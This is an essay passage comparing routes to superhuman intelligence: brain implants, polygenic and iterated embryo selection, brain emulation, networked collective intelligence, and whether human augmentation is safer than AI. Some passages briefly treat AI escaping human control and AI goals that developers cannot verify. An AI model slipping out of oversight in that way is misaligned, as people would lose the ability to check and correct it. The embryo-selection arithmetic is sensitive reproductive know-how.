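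Munkittrick defines intelligence as the ability to analyse a situation, determine a problem, develop a solution and carry it out. This definition concerns what a system achieves, so AI could count as intelligent even if it only searches through possibilities very fast. More everyday evidence supports this view, as *AutoAnalysis* found that people and generative AI performed much alike when working separately on creative tasks.

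The economic argument has fared no better. Munkittrick thought it pointless to build machines for things humans do naturally well, but employers often pay people to do those things. They have an obvious reason to want cheaper programming, illustration or research.

People still do some of the work; at OpenAI, for instance, they set the research priorities. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes dividing scientific work between people and AI according to which has shown greater competence at each task and which has information the other lacks. When they disagree, a physical experiment may have to settle the matter. The paper warns against keeping a human in the loop only as a formality.

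Under this division, people might still choose the goals after they had stopped supplying the ideas. That would help make the outcome human-centred in the sense of keeping people in control, but it doesn't support Munkittrick's prediction that the blend of human and computer would win because the human half made it more capable. A person who contributes only goals makes the system more answerable to people, but may also make it slower than a rival system with no human in it.

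### How implants read and write

The third premise concerns the connection between brain and computer. Brain–computer interfaces that read from the brain rely on spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. An electrode next to a neuron picks up the change in voltage, and a chip amplifies and digitises it. While the user attempts or imagines a movement, software learns which patterns of spikes go with which intention. It can then translate new patterns into cursor movements, clicks or words. Electrodes further from the neurons pick up the combined activity of many cells, which carries less detail, but implanting them can require less invasive surgery.

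An electrode can write to the brain by passing a small current that makes nearby neurons fire. Cochlear implants stimulate the auditory nerve this way and let many deaf people follow speech. However, the current spreads, so each electrode usually activates many neurons together. Engineers know roughly how to encode a sound for the auditory nerve, but nobody knows which neurons to stimulate to convey an idea.

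Munkittrick's examples, such as cochlear implants and bionic eyes, mostly send signals into the nervous system, while the best-known newer devices mostly read signals from it. His blended mind would need devices that do both at high speed, and in parts of the brain that deal with more than movement or the senses.

| Device | Position of the electrodes | Electrodes | Use in people |
|---|---|---|---|
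| Neuralink N1 | On fine threads in the motor cortex, which controls movement | 1,024 | 21 people by January 2026 |
| Synchron Stentrode | In a blood vessel beside the motor cortex | 16 | 10 people in its first two trials |
| Precision Layer 7 | On a thin film on the brain's surface | 1,024 | Dozens of people, for short periods |
| Paradromics Connexus | In the cortex | 421 | US approval for a first long-term trial in November 2025 |
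| Blackrock Utah array | In the cortex | About 100 per array | Dozens of people since 2004 |

The count of 21 comes from Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), a fan site's account of a Neuralink update. The count includes participants in Britain, where surgeons operated on seven people between October and December 2025, according to UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*.

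Neuralink has grown more slowly than it planned. ElonX's *Neuralink statistics* reports that the company had told investors to expect 38 implants by the end of 2025 and 616 by the end of 2027. Co-founder Elon Musk has promised "high-volume" production. In The Debrief's *Neuralink reaches 21 patients*, the head of the rival firm INBRAIN interprets this as hundreds of implants a year, moving towards the low thousands.

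Researchers usually measure the speed of a brain-controlled cursor by asking the user to select highlighted squares on a grid. If the grid has *N* squares, then

bits per second = log₂(*N* − 1) × (correct selections − wrong selections) / seconds

Making one correct selection per second on a 30 by 30 grid equals about 9.8 bits per second. Neuralink says able-bodied people using a mouse reach 8 to 10 bits per second. Tesla North reports that several participants have exceeded that range, and that one, named Nick, passed 10 bits per second within his first week.

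Adding electrodes does not always make an implant faster. Many of the electrode threads in Neuralink's first patient slipped out of place within weeks, but engineers restored and then improved his speed by changing the software. In a 2024 study at the University of California, Davis, an implant with 256 electrodes let a man with motor neurone disease talk through a computer with 97% accuracy at about 32 words a minute, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation.

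Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, wants to avoid putting electrodes in the brain. It announced about $250 million in funding in January 2026, with OpenAI among the investors. It plans to connect with neurons using molecules and to send and receive signals with methods such as ultrasound, which can reach deep into the brain. If this worked, it could reach far more neurons without threads in the tissue, and healthy people might be willing to use it. At its launch, the company described this as long-term research and had no product to test.

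### Ten bits per second

Vinge wrote that a link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that the surgeon might not have to choose the target neurons precisely, because the brain would learn to use the link. He thought plugging into the optic nerve might provide about 1 million bits per second. Measured by cursor control, the best current implants reach about 10 bits per second, which is a tenth of the first figure and a hundred-thousandth of the second.

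The main obstacle may be how slowly people process information, rather than the engineering. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister argue in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025) that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits per second, whatever the activity. A fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit of information, which gives 10 bits per second. Someone who memorises a scrambled Rubik's Cube takes in about 65 bits, since there are roughly 43 billion billion arrangements. A champion does this in about five and a half seconds, or about 12 bits per second.

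The senses, by contrast, take in about a billion bits per second. Zheng and Meister conclude that the brain discards nearly all of this and handles one small stream of decisions at a time. They predict that Musk would communicate with a computer through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and suggest that a telephone would work just as well.

Other neuroscientists think the estimate leaves out most of what the brain does. In a 2025 reply, *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second*, Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski point to the constant unconscious work of controlling the body. A person typing also holds a posture, adjusts dozens of muscles and reacts to small disturbances, none of which is included in the count of letters. An implant might tap some of this activity.

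The reply corrects the claim about the whole brain but gives less support to the cybernetic singularity, which depends on joining a computer to deliberate thought. A faster connection to the back muscles would not improve anyone's understanding of physics. However, 10 bits per second is a rate of behaviour, and nobody has shown that thought inside the brain is limited to that rate. The brain's hemispheres, which Munkittrick uses as his model, communicate directly through about 200 million nerve fibres, whereas a Neuralink implant has 1,024 electrodes.

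Vinge thought that adding a fast channel alongside the brain's existing pathways would be "vastly more intractable" than using the optic nerve. He wondered whether it might work if the electrodes were present while the brain was forming, and proposed experiments on animal embryos. Even if this succeeded, it would not help people whose brains have already developed.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, formalises the bottleneck. Let Φ be the brain's processing capacity and *I* the flow of information between brain and machine. The machine's capacity can grow without limit, but the brain has to handle everything that passes between them, so *I* cannot exceed Φ. If a person's consent counts as genuine only when the brain does the deciding, then Φ also limits how much a person can genuinely decide, and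 AI that improves exponentially will eventually exceed that limit.

Kitamura therefore proposes adding brain organoids, small pieces of brain tissue grown from stem cells, to raise Φ. In the model, Kitamura simply assumes that this tissue could expand a person's capacity without limit and that larger organoids pose a greater risk to the person's identity. The argument about consent is more useful than the remedy. It limits only how much of the combined system's thinking the person can take part in, not how intelligent the system can become.

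A partnership between a person and a computer can be useful even if the link between them is slow. A company director can steer thousands of employees with a few sentences a day, because the employees do the rest of the thinking. But giving instructions does not make the director thousands of times more intelligent, and the director can give the same instructions by telephone. If nearly all the thinking happens in the machine, the partnership is hard to distinguish from an AI with a human supervisor.

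### Restoring a function and exceeding the normal range

Neuralink's participants have gained a great deal, but they started with severe disabilities. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* reports that the British trial accepts people who cannot walk and who have little or no ability to use a computer, phone or tablet by hand. Matching an ordinary mouse user means they can write, work and play again, but a healthy person who can already use a mouse would undergo brain surgery for no improvement in control.

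A cursor that slightly outpaces a typical mouse user exceeds the normal range only in the narrow sense of faster pointing, and it doesn't improve memory, reasoning or imagination. Some experiments come closer to doing that. In 2018, researchers at Wake Forest and the University of Southern California recorded patterns from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and played them back through the same electrodes. Recall improved by about a third. The participants were a small group of epilepsy patients who already had electrodes for medical reasons, and epilepsy often damages memory, so this too may have been partial restoration.

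Evidence for the cybernetic singularity would have to come from healthy volunteers doing something with an implant that they could not do with a screen, a keyboard and the same software. Neuralink's trials for people with paralysis cannot provide that comparison, because their participants are unable to use an ordinary keyboard.

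## Genetic enhancement, brain emulation and networked groups

People might also surpass present human intelligence without implants. Parents could choose embryos by their genes, engineers could copy a person's brain into a computer, or a very large group of people could become so well connected that it outthinks any individual.

### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos, of which the clinic transfers one or two to the womb. Before the transfer, a laboratory can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. No single gene has much influence on intelligence, but thousands of common variants each have a tiny association with it. Researchers estimate these associations by comparing the DNA and test results of hundreds of thousands of people. A polygenic score adds them up:

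score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + β₃x₃ + …

Each *x* is the number of copies of a variant that the embryo carries (0, 1 or 2), and each β is the estimated effect of one copy. Parents who wanted a more intelligent child would choose the embryo with the highest score. Their average gain over a random choice is

gain = expected best of *n* × spread among siblings × accuracy of the score

The expected best of *n* is how many standard deviations the highest of *n* random draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average. It is 1.54 for ten embryos. *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points for the spread. This fits a population in which genes account for half the variance in IQ, since half of the genetic variance occurs between siblings and √(0.5 × 0.5 × 15²) = 7.5. Accuracy is the correlation between the score and the genetic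 part of IQ.

With a perfect genetic predictor, choosing the best of ten embryos gains 1.54 × 7.5 = 11.5 IQ points, the same figure that Shulman and Bostrom obtained by simulating ten million couples. With a correlation of 0.2, the gain is only 2.3 points.

| Embryos | Expected best (standard deviations) | Gain with a perfect score | Gain with a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.2 | 0.8 |
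| 5 | 1.16 | 8.7 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 | 4.9 |

Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain from selection, so improving the genetic score used to rank them helps far more than adding embryos. A typical IVF cycle produces about five usable embryos.

In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019) used simulated embryos to estimate how much selection could raise IQ. They randomly paired the DNA of Greek men to simulate 500 couples, generated embryos for each couple and ranked them with a genetic score that explained 4.3% of the variance in measured IQ. The top-ranked of ten embryos came out about 3 IQ points above the average, and the top-ranked of five about 2.5 points above it.

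These gains are larger than the table suggests for a correlation of about 0.2, because the table uses the correlation with the genetic part of IQ. A predictor that explains 4.3% of the variance has a correlation of 0.21 with measured IQ, which also reflects upbringing and chance. If genes account for half the variance, its correlation with the genetic part is about 0.29. The formula then gives a gain of 3.4 points, reasonably close to the simulation.

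Individual children would vary widely around these averages. Karavani and colleagues considered a future score that explained 15% of the variance in IQ. If average parents chose the best of ten embryos, their child's expected IQ would be about 106, but the child would still have about a one in four chance of an IQ below 100.

Karavani and colleagues also checked height predictions against 28 families averaging about ten grown children each. According to Science News' *Why screening DNA for ‘designer babies’ probably won’t work*, the child with the highest score was the tallest in seven families and below the family average in five. Guessing would have picked the tallest child in only three or four families, so the score was clearly informative. But it explained about a quarter of the variance in height, far more than the IQ score explained for intelligence.

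Scores also tend to predict less well among siblings, which is the comparison parents make when choosing an embryo. Emily Merchant, a historian of science quoted by UC Davis, reports that a score for years of education explains about 15% of the variance among unrelated white Americans but only about 5% among siblings. The score partly reflects the advantage of growing up in a particular kind of family, which siblings share.

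### What companies sell and what the law allows

The American company Nucleus Genomics launched an embryo-ranking service in June 2025 and announced more powerful models in September 2026. Its intelligence model uses about 7 million genetic variants and explained about 19% of the variation among siblings in a test on roughly 40,000 people. Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ* points out that the company's figure of 14.3 IQ points is the expected gap between the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked of ten embryos. The highest-ranked embryo would be expected to score about 7.2 points above an average one.

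The smaller figure is consistent with the 19%. If siblings' measured IQs correlate at 0.5, their standard deviation within a family is about 10.6 points, which gives a gain of 1.54 × 10.6 × √0.19, or about 7.1 points. It is less certain whether the 19% will hold up. One critical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates that even the best possible score of this kind would gain only about 6 points from ten embryos. A more favourable one, *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, puts the limit for common variants at 9 points. The people in Nucleus's test all had European ancestry, and scores usually predict less well for other groups. Nobody has followed children born after such selection to see how they turned out.

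In September 2026, the National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's self-regulatory body, concluded that Nucleus had not shown it could accurately identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. It recommended that the company change or drop several claims, and Nucleus said it would appeal. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), the American Society for Reproductive Medicine advises clinics not to offer polygenic screening outside research for now, even for medical purposes. It considers choosing embryos for intelligence beyond the scope of reproductive medicine. One of its concerns is that a genetic variant can affect several traits, so parents who select for one may unknowingly change others.

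Neither body's advice has the force of law. CBS News reported in *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026) that Nucleus was still offering intelligence predictions in December 2026. *The False Promise of Polygenetic Risk Scores and Genetic Screening* (Waters, Graham and colleagues, 2025), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, which opposes the practice, calls federal oversight "fragmented and inadequate".

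British law is stricter. Clinics may test embryos only for purposes listed in the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, such as detecting a serious inherited illness, and selecting for intelligence is not one of them. But patients can ask for their embryos' genetic data, and in December 2025 the Guardian reported that some had sent it to an American company, Herasight, for ranking. A national ban on selection is therefore hard to enforce once a clinic has produced the data for a permitted test.

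### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

Choosing once among ten embryos would leave nearly every child well within the present human range. A larger change would require iterated embryo selection, which Shulman described in 2009:

1. Score a batch of embryos and keep the best.
2. Take stem cells from those embryos and turn them into eggs and sperm.
3. Combine the eggs and sperm to make new embryos.
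4. Repeat, and let an embryo from the last round develop into a child.

Many generations of selection could fit into a few years because no one has to grow up between rounds. According to EA Forum's *iterated embryo selection*, the method could in theory raise a trait by several standard deviations. If every round gained as much as the first, five rounds of choosing the best of ten embryos would add about 58 IQ points with a perfect score and about 12 with a correlation of 0.2.

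Later rounds of selection would probably gain less. As selection makes the embryos more alike, there is less variation to choose from. Many of the variants in a score are markers that lie near the DNA that affects the trait, and repeated shuffling of the chromosomes separates the two. Researchers also estimate the scores from living people, so they cannot check whether the effects still add up in someone with far more favourable variants than anyone has ever had, who might be extraordinarily able or might be ill.

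The immediate obstacle is making the eggs and sperm. Researchers have produced both from stem cells in mice, but doing this with human cells has proved much harder. In 2025 a team at Oregon Health & Science University put the nuclei of skin cells into donated human eggs and induced them to discard about half of their chromosomes. Roughly 9% of the fertilised eggs developed for six days, and their chromosomes were abnormal. Even a perfected version would use up a donated egg every time, which would make many rounds of selection impractical.

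Editing embryos' DNA could introduce variants that neither parent carries. But an editor would need to know which variants cause a difference, and a polygenic score mostly identifies variants that occur alongside the causal ones. The editor would also have to make a great many changes without damaging anything else. Iterated selection and editing could both turn reproduction into what Chalmers calls an extendible method, but the people they produced would need about two decades to grow up before they could help improve the method.

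### Scanning, mapping and simulating a brain

Brain emulation starts from a mind that already exists. Researchers would record how the neurons behave in a living brain, then preserve the brain, slice it and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software would trace every neuron and connection to produce a wiring diagram called a connectome. The researchers would then build a computer model with the same connections and adjust it until its activity matched the recordings.

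*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same outputs as the brain, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but it would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary never mentions. An emulation of the writer's brain would remember the event if and only if the writer did.

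Mapping has progressed furthest in very small animals. Scientists have complete connectomes of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, and of the adult fruit fly. The map of the female fly's brain, released in 2024, contains 139,255 neurons, and correcting the software's tracing took about 33 person-years. In September 2026, the Janelia research campus, Google and their partners published a map of about 166,700 neurons in a male fly, introduced in *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly’s brain map* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026). This map includes the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can trace signals from the brain to the body.

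| Brain | Synapse-level mapping in the 2025 report |
|---|---|
| *C. elegans* | About ten complete maps |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of a female brain and of a male brain and nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged several times, with tracing and correction under way |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 of some 16,000 neurons fully checked |

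The human sample is less than a millionth of a brain. Current projects aim to map ten cubic millimetres of mouse brain, or 2–3% of the whole. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a whole mouse brain would take up about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes), and images of a human brain more than two thousand times as much.

The cost of tracing a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At that rate, tracing a mouse's roughly 70 million neurons would cost $7 billion, and tracing a human's 86 billion would cost $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and more tangled than a zebrafish larva's, which would raise the cost, but better AI tracing keeps lowering it.

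Computing power is a smaller problem. Simulating a simplified mouse brain would take about 100 trillion operations a second, which a single advanced chip could perform. But it would also need one or two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds, so the simulation would have to run on many chips that exchange data quickly.

### What the fly simulations leave out

A wiring diagram can explain a surprising amount of behaviour. In a 2024 simulation of a fly brain, Philip Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron the same properties. Each one summed its inputs, gradually leaked charge and fired when it reached a threshold. They set the strength of each connection by multiplying its number of synapses by one constant for the whole brain and giving the result a positive or negative sign. The model nevertheless predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming.

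In March 2026, the company Eon Systems connected a model of this kind to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) notes that this fly cannot form memories, because the model's connections do not change with experience. An emulated scientist who could not learn would be useless for research, however faithfully the model reproduced their first few seconds of thought.

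The release of the male fly connectome led hobbyists to make videos of fly brains playing computer games. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) examined the available code and found that most demonstrations did not show a working loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title had learned a single song and made little use of what it saw. In other demonstrations, a flexible program trained on top of the connectome produced most of the behaviour.

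Tuthill and colleagues (2026) show in *The digital sphinx* how misleading such behaviour can be. They connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly's body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated body walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the realistic walking did not show whether the model of the nervous system was right.

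A better test compares activity inside the model with activity inside a living brain. *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes how researchers linked 96 simulated leg muscles to the motor neurons that control them in the fly's connectome. When they prompted the digital fly to turn left or right, neurons running from its brain to its nerve cord became active in patterns like those in living flies. Activating the same neurons while the digital fly walked forward made it turn. These results are evidence that similar internal causes produce movement in the model and in living flies, but only for walking.

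Much of the missing information does not appear in a wiring diagram. Mineault points out that the number of synapses between two neurons does not give the exact strength or delay of the connection, or the electrical properties of either cell. Hormones and other chemical signals also change how whole circuits behave, and most models omit them. Nobody yet knows which of these details an emulation needs.

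Recording the activity of neurons could fill some of the gaps, but it lags behind mapping. By late 2025, nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons simultaneously, with each neuron measured individually. The best coverage was about 80% in larval zebrafish and 50% in *C. elegans*, and the recordings were usually too slow to detect individual spikes. Zanichelli and colleagues expect physical limits to rule out complete recordings of mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose studying small animals to learn how structure determines function, then inferring the function of larger brains from their structure.

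A difference between flies and mammals may be a problem for that plan. Wiring is very similar from one fly to the next and largely fixes what each circuit does, whereas learning shapes much of the mammalian cortex. Differences between people's minds depend heavily on what each person has learned, so success with flies is weaker evidence for emulating people than one might expect from the similar methods.

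### Would the upload be conscious?

An emulation of a particular person is usually called an upload. In destructive uploading, technicians would preserve, slice and scan the brain, then run a model built from the scan. In gradual uploading, they would replace the brain's parts one at a time with artificial components that do the same job, while the person stays awake. Nondestructive uploading would scan the brain and leave it intact.

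Chalmers uses a thought experiment about gradual replacement to argue that a brain emulation would be conscious. Suppose surgeons replace one neuron after another with a chip that responds to every input exactly as the neuron did, so the person's behaviour never changes. If the final system isn't conscious, consciousness must have either vanished at a single replacement or faded along the way. Chalmers thinks it would be strange for one neuron among billions to make all the difference. If consciousness faded, the person would at some stage sincerely report vivid colours and sharp pains while experiencing almost nothing, even though their reasoning worked perfectly. He finds this implausible too, and concludes that consciousness would most likely remain throughout.

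The argument is strong against the view that the pattern of activity in the brain matters but silicon is the wrong material. It is weaker against theories that predict a mismatch between behaviour and experience. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory holds that consciousness depends on how a system's physical parts affect one another. On this theory, an ordinary computer could run a perfect simulation of a brain and have almost no consciousness, because the causal structure of its circuits is nothing like a brain's. Chips wired together like neurons might have more. Pearce objects that a digital computer cannot bind its many separate operations into a single experience.

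No behavioural test could settle this, because the upload is designed to say whatever the original would have said. Both sides would therefore expect a positive report from the first upload.

### Would it be the same person?

An upload could be conscious without being the person whose brain was scanned. Nondestructive uploading would leave the original alive, so there would be two people with the same memories, and most people would say that the original is the one with the body. Destructive uploading produces the same upload but kills the original, and it is hard to see how that death could make the upload the same person as the original.

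Gradual uploading suggests instead that a person could survive being uploaded. Few people think that replacing 1% of someone's brain with a perfect substitute would kill them, and replacing another 1% a month later would seem no worse. After a hundred such steps, none of the biological brain would remain, yet there would be no point at which one person plausibly ended and another began. If the steps took hours instead of months, and then only seconds, gradual uploading would become very like destructive uploading, so an optimist can argue that people survive both.

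Philosophers who think a person is essentially a living organism deny that the person would survive even if the brain were replaced slowly. Others think survival requires only the right continuity of memory, character and intention, which an upload would have. Derek Parfit thought people should care about this continuity, whether or not it amounts to being the same person. Chalmers prefers gradual uploading and remains unsure about destructive uploading.

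Current research, however, leads towards destructive uploading, because mapping a connectome requires a dead, sliced brain. Philosophers find replacing neurons in a living person the most reassuring version of uploading, but engineers have the least idea how to build it. It would need billions of tiny devices that could each learn a cell's behaviour and then take its place, and none of the fly or mouse projects brings that any closer.

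Copying adds a practical problem about personal identity. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines an economy run by enormous numbers of uploads copied from a few hundred exceptionally productive people. A thousand copies cannot all be the same individual as the original, since they are not the same individual as one another. These doubts matter for the outcome because a society of copies might contain nobody who had survived from before the singularity. They would not stop uploads from becoming superintelligent, which depends on what uploads can do.

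### A network that wakes up

In 1993, Vinge thought that the network route, based on the Internet, was advancing fastest and might lead to a singularity before any other. In 2008 he distinguished two versions. In one, humanity together with its networks, computers and databases becomes effective enough to count as a superhuman being. In the other, the superhuman being is a network of small processors embedded in everyday objects.

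Heylighen developed the most detailed argument for this route in his reply to Chalmers, *A Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argues that intelligence develops from a constant, rich exchange with the world through senses and action, not inside an isolated processor, and that people extend their intelligence with notebooks, instruments and other people. A machine that only redesigned its own software would be cut off from that exchange. He concludes that superhuman intelligence can emerge only in a distributed form, as a self-organising network of people, computers and other technology, which he calls the global brain.

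The network would learn somewhat like a brain, in which neurons that are active together strengthen their connections. In the 1990s, Heylighen and Johan Bollen built an experimental web of pages whose links grew stronger when readers followed them, so the web gradually reorganised itself around what people found related. Search engines and recommendation systems now do something similar on a vast scale, but their owners often tune them to hold attention or sell advertising, which does not necessarily make people wiser.

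Heylighen's premise that intelligence needs contact with the world is reasonable, but it does not fully support the conclusion. A single AI system could be embodied through cameras, robots and laboratory instruments without being a global brain or needing people as parts. Recent AI results in mathematics also show that narrow contact is enough in some fields, since a proof-checking program can verify whether a system has succeeded. Heylighen's argument is more convincing for biology or politics, where learning whether an idea works may take years of dealing with patients or voters.

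It is also unclear what would count as a network waking up. No one person knows how to build an airliner from raw materials, yet large organisations do it routinely. If that is enough, humanity became a superhuman designer long ago. But a thousand people may not be able to solve a hard problem that none of them can solve alone, because many problems do not divide into parts. To count as having woken up, a network would have to outdo the best individuals in nearly every field, including those that depend on one person seeing a connection.

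In 1999, for example, Kasparov played a single game of chess over the Internet against more than 50,000 people from some 75 countries. They voted on each move after young experts suggested options and players debated them online. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months. The crowd played far better than its typical member could have, but not as well as the best individual.

Simple statistics explain part of the difficulty. Suppose *n* people estimate a quantity, with errors of typical size σ, and the errors of any two people correlate at ρ. The typical error of their average is

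σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), a hundred people are ten times as accurate as one. If ρ is 0.2, a hundred people are only about 2.2 times as accurate, and adding a billion more makes almost no difference. A global brain would need to spread knowledge without making everyone think alike, because connecting people more closely helps them share discoveries but also exposes them to the same mistakes, which can raise ρ.

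### Do groups have an intelligence of their own?

Psychologists have looked for a group equivalent of *g*, the general intelligence factor. For *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Anita Woolley and colleagues had 699 people work in groups of two to five on tasks such as solving puzzles, brainstorming and negotiating. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation in their scores.

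The members' own intelligence predicted this factor only weakly. Groups did better when members were good at reading emotions from photographs of eyes and when no one dominated the conversation. If that is right, changing how members interact could make a group more intelligent without changing the members themselves.

Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta found nearly the opposite in *Smart groups of smart people* (2017). Across three studies with 312 people, individual IQ accounted for about 80% of the differences between groups, and equal turn-taking had no effect. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson argued the same year that the original evidence for a general factor was weak and that a few groups making little effort on every task could produce a similar pattern.

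*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (2021), by Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues, is the largest analysis so far, combining 22 studies that covered 5,279 people in 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how well members worked together predicted it better than their individual skill did. This makes the factor more credible, but several of the paper's authors had also worked on the original study, and the small teams in such experiments usually worked together only briefly. The dispute over individual ability is partly about how much ability varied within the tested groups, since a trait that varies little cannot predict much.

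Even if this result were settled, it would only modestly support the idea of a global brain. It would show that some groups of four work together better than others, but not that the advantage keeps growing with group size, or that intelligent groups can design still more intelligent ones, which a singularity by this route would require.

### Where teams of AI agents belong

Large teams of AI agents are also networks. The roughly 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem divided the work among themselves, somewhat as a scientific community does. They could be evidence for the network route if only the number of minds mattered.

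Vinge's networks include their users. By Eden's distinction, a team of AI agents separate from any human mind belongs to the AI-driven route, even if it is spread over many data centres and people chose the problem. One test is to imagine replacing everyone in the system except those who set its goals with AI agents. If the system would do much worse because the agents lack the people's judgement, local knowledge or ideas, then the people are part of its intelligence and it is a network in Vinge's sense.

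Many research laboratories are still mixed in this way, and one could pass from one category to the other without any visible event as agents took over more of the thinking. Heylighen might answer that AI agents remain part of the global brain because they learned from what people wrote and act on a world that people built. But that definition would include every current AI system, even one that escaped human control, so the global brain would no longer be an alternative to the AI-driven singularity.

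Agent teams also fail differently from crowds of people. Copies of one model have the same training and are likely to make similar mistakes, so asking thousands of them the same question may add little. They gain more by trying different approaches and checking the results, which works best where a reliable check exists. People have more varied experience, which may be their most lasting contribution to a network that includes more capable machines.

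## Whether augmenting humans would be the safer route

Intelligence amplification (IA) has one clear advantage over building a separate AI, which is that most forms of it pass the succession test that an AI-driven singularity fails. A person with an implant, or a child whose parents chose among embryos, starts life as a human being. But IA isn't automatically better than AI on control or welfare.

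| Route | Do people keep control? | Do the superintelligent beings begin as humans? | Do people fare well? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate AI | Only if they can check and refuse what it proposes | No | It depends on the AI's goals |
| Implants | The user does, unless the attached software or its owner makes the decisions | Yes | Users may; everyone else depends on them |
| Genetic enhancement | Yes, though perhaps only the enhanced | Yes | Children live with risks their parents chose |
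| Brain emulation | Whoever runs the computers can pause, copy or delete an upload | Only if an upload continues a human life | Only if uploads are conscious and their lives go well |
| Networks of people and machines | Perhaps nobody could refuse what the network does | Partly | It depends on who runs the network, and for what |

Munkittrick thought that joining minds to computers would avoid the dangers of AI, and advocates of other enhancements give similar reasons. Together, their safety case has four premises:

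1. Augmented people keep human values.
2. Change is gradual, so nobody gets far ahead of everyone else.
3. Everyone who undergoes a change has consented to it.
4. A human being stays in charge of the result.

### Vinge's retreat

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), Vinge hoped that discussing intelligence amplification would yield "some clearly safer approaches to the Singularity". By the end of the discussion, he was sure only that people should consider the proposals and that they might give humanity more options.

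Vinge doubted that augmenting humans would be safer, partly because a reviewer had warned of a "sinister elite". He also thought that millions of years of evolution had taught people to see competition as deadly, and that a mind built from scratch might be much more benign than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". His doubts extended to less personal forms of intelligence amplification (IA). He wanted software that would help a team think almost as a single organism, but noted that in politics it would simply enforce the power of whoever made the rules.

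He offers his comparison of evolved and built minds as a guess. A machine that inherited no rivalry might also have inherited no sympathy. Today's AI systems are also not built from scratch in his sense, because they learn from human writing and could pick up people's competitive habits from it.

Vinge also saw that competition had already become less deadly in one way, because losers in the modern world can copy the winners' methods and join their enterprises. That might hold among augmented people too, but only while the losers could still learn the methods or had something to offer.

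### Would augmented people keep human values?

The best argument that augmenting humans would be safer is that an adult who receives a better memory already has a conscience and people they love. AI developers, by contrast, have to instil a system's goals through training, and they can't be certain what it has learned. Munkittrick went further and expected an augmented person's self-interest to expand until it matched humanity's, although he did not explain why.

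Human values have not been enough to protect weaker species. Eden argues that the danger from a superintelligence, artificial or posthuman, is indifference, and that the danger grows with the gap in intelligence. People keep pigs in cramped cages because they like bacon, not because they want to enslave pigs. Hunters wiped out the sea mink without intending to. An augmented person could therefore keep all their values and still treat ordinary people badly, if those values gave little weight to far less capable beings.

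Values may also change. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that the world should slow the development of AI until someone could build it with stable, desirable goals. In a reply reprinted on LessWrong as *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson says that their worry has little to do with AI. When change speeds up, people see more of it in a lifetime, so older people share the world with younger ones who are more powerful and want different things. Hanson thinks it makes little difference whether those descendants are "machines or biological meat". Parents have always tried to pass on their values, with modest success. He compares people who want complete control over their descendants' values to political totalitarians, though he concedes that their approach deserves consideration.

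Readers of the post objected that human generations differ only slightly compared with the range of possible minds. Children seldom have both the means and the desire to exterminate their parents. One reader added that a brain emulation doesn't need anyone to give it values, because it inherits the original person's.

That is a good answer for the first upload or the first person with a powerful implant, but a weaker one for a mind that has altered itself many times. As a crude illustration, if each round of enhancement preserved 99% of what someone cares about, about 90% would remain after ten rounds but only 37% after a hundred. Losing some old commitments need not be bad, and slow change gives friends and relatives time to notice a worrying loss. But the premise is most likely to hold for modest enhancements, which would not produce a superintelligence.

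### Could someone get far ahead?

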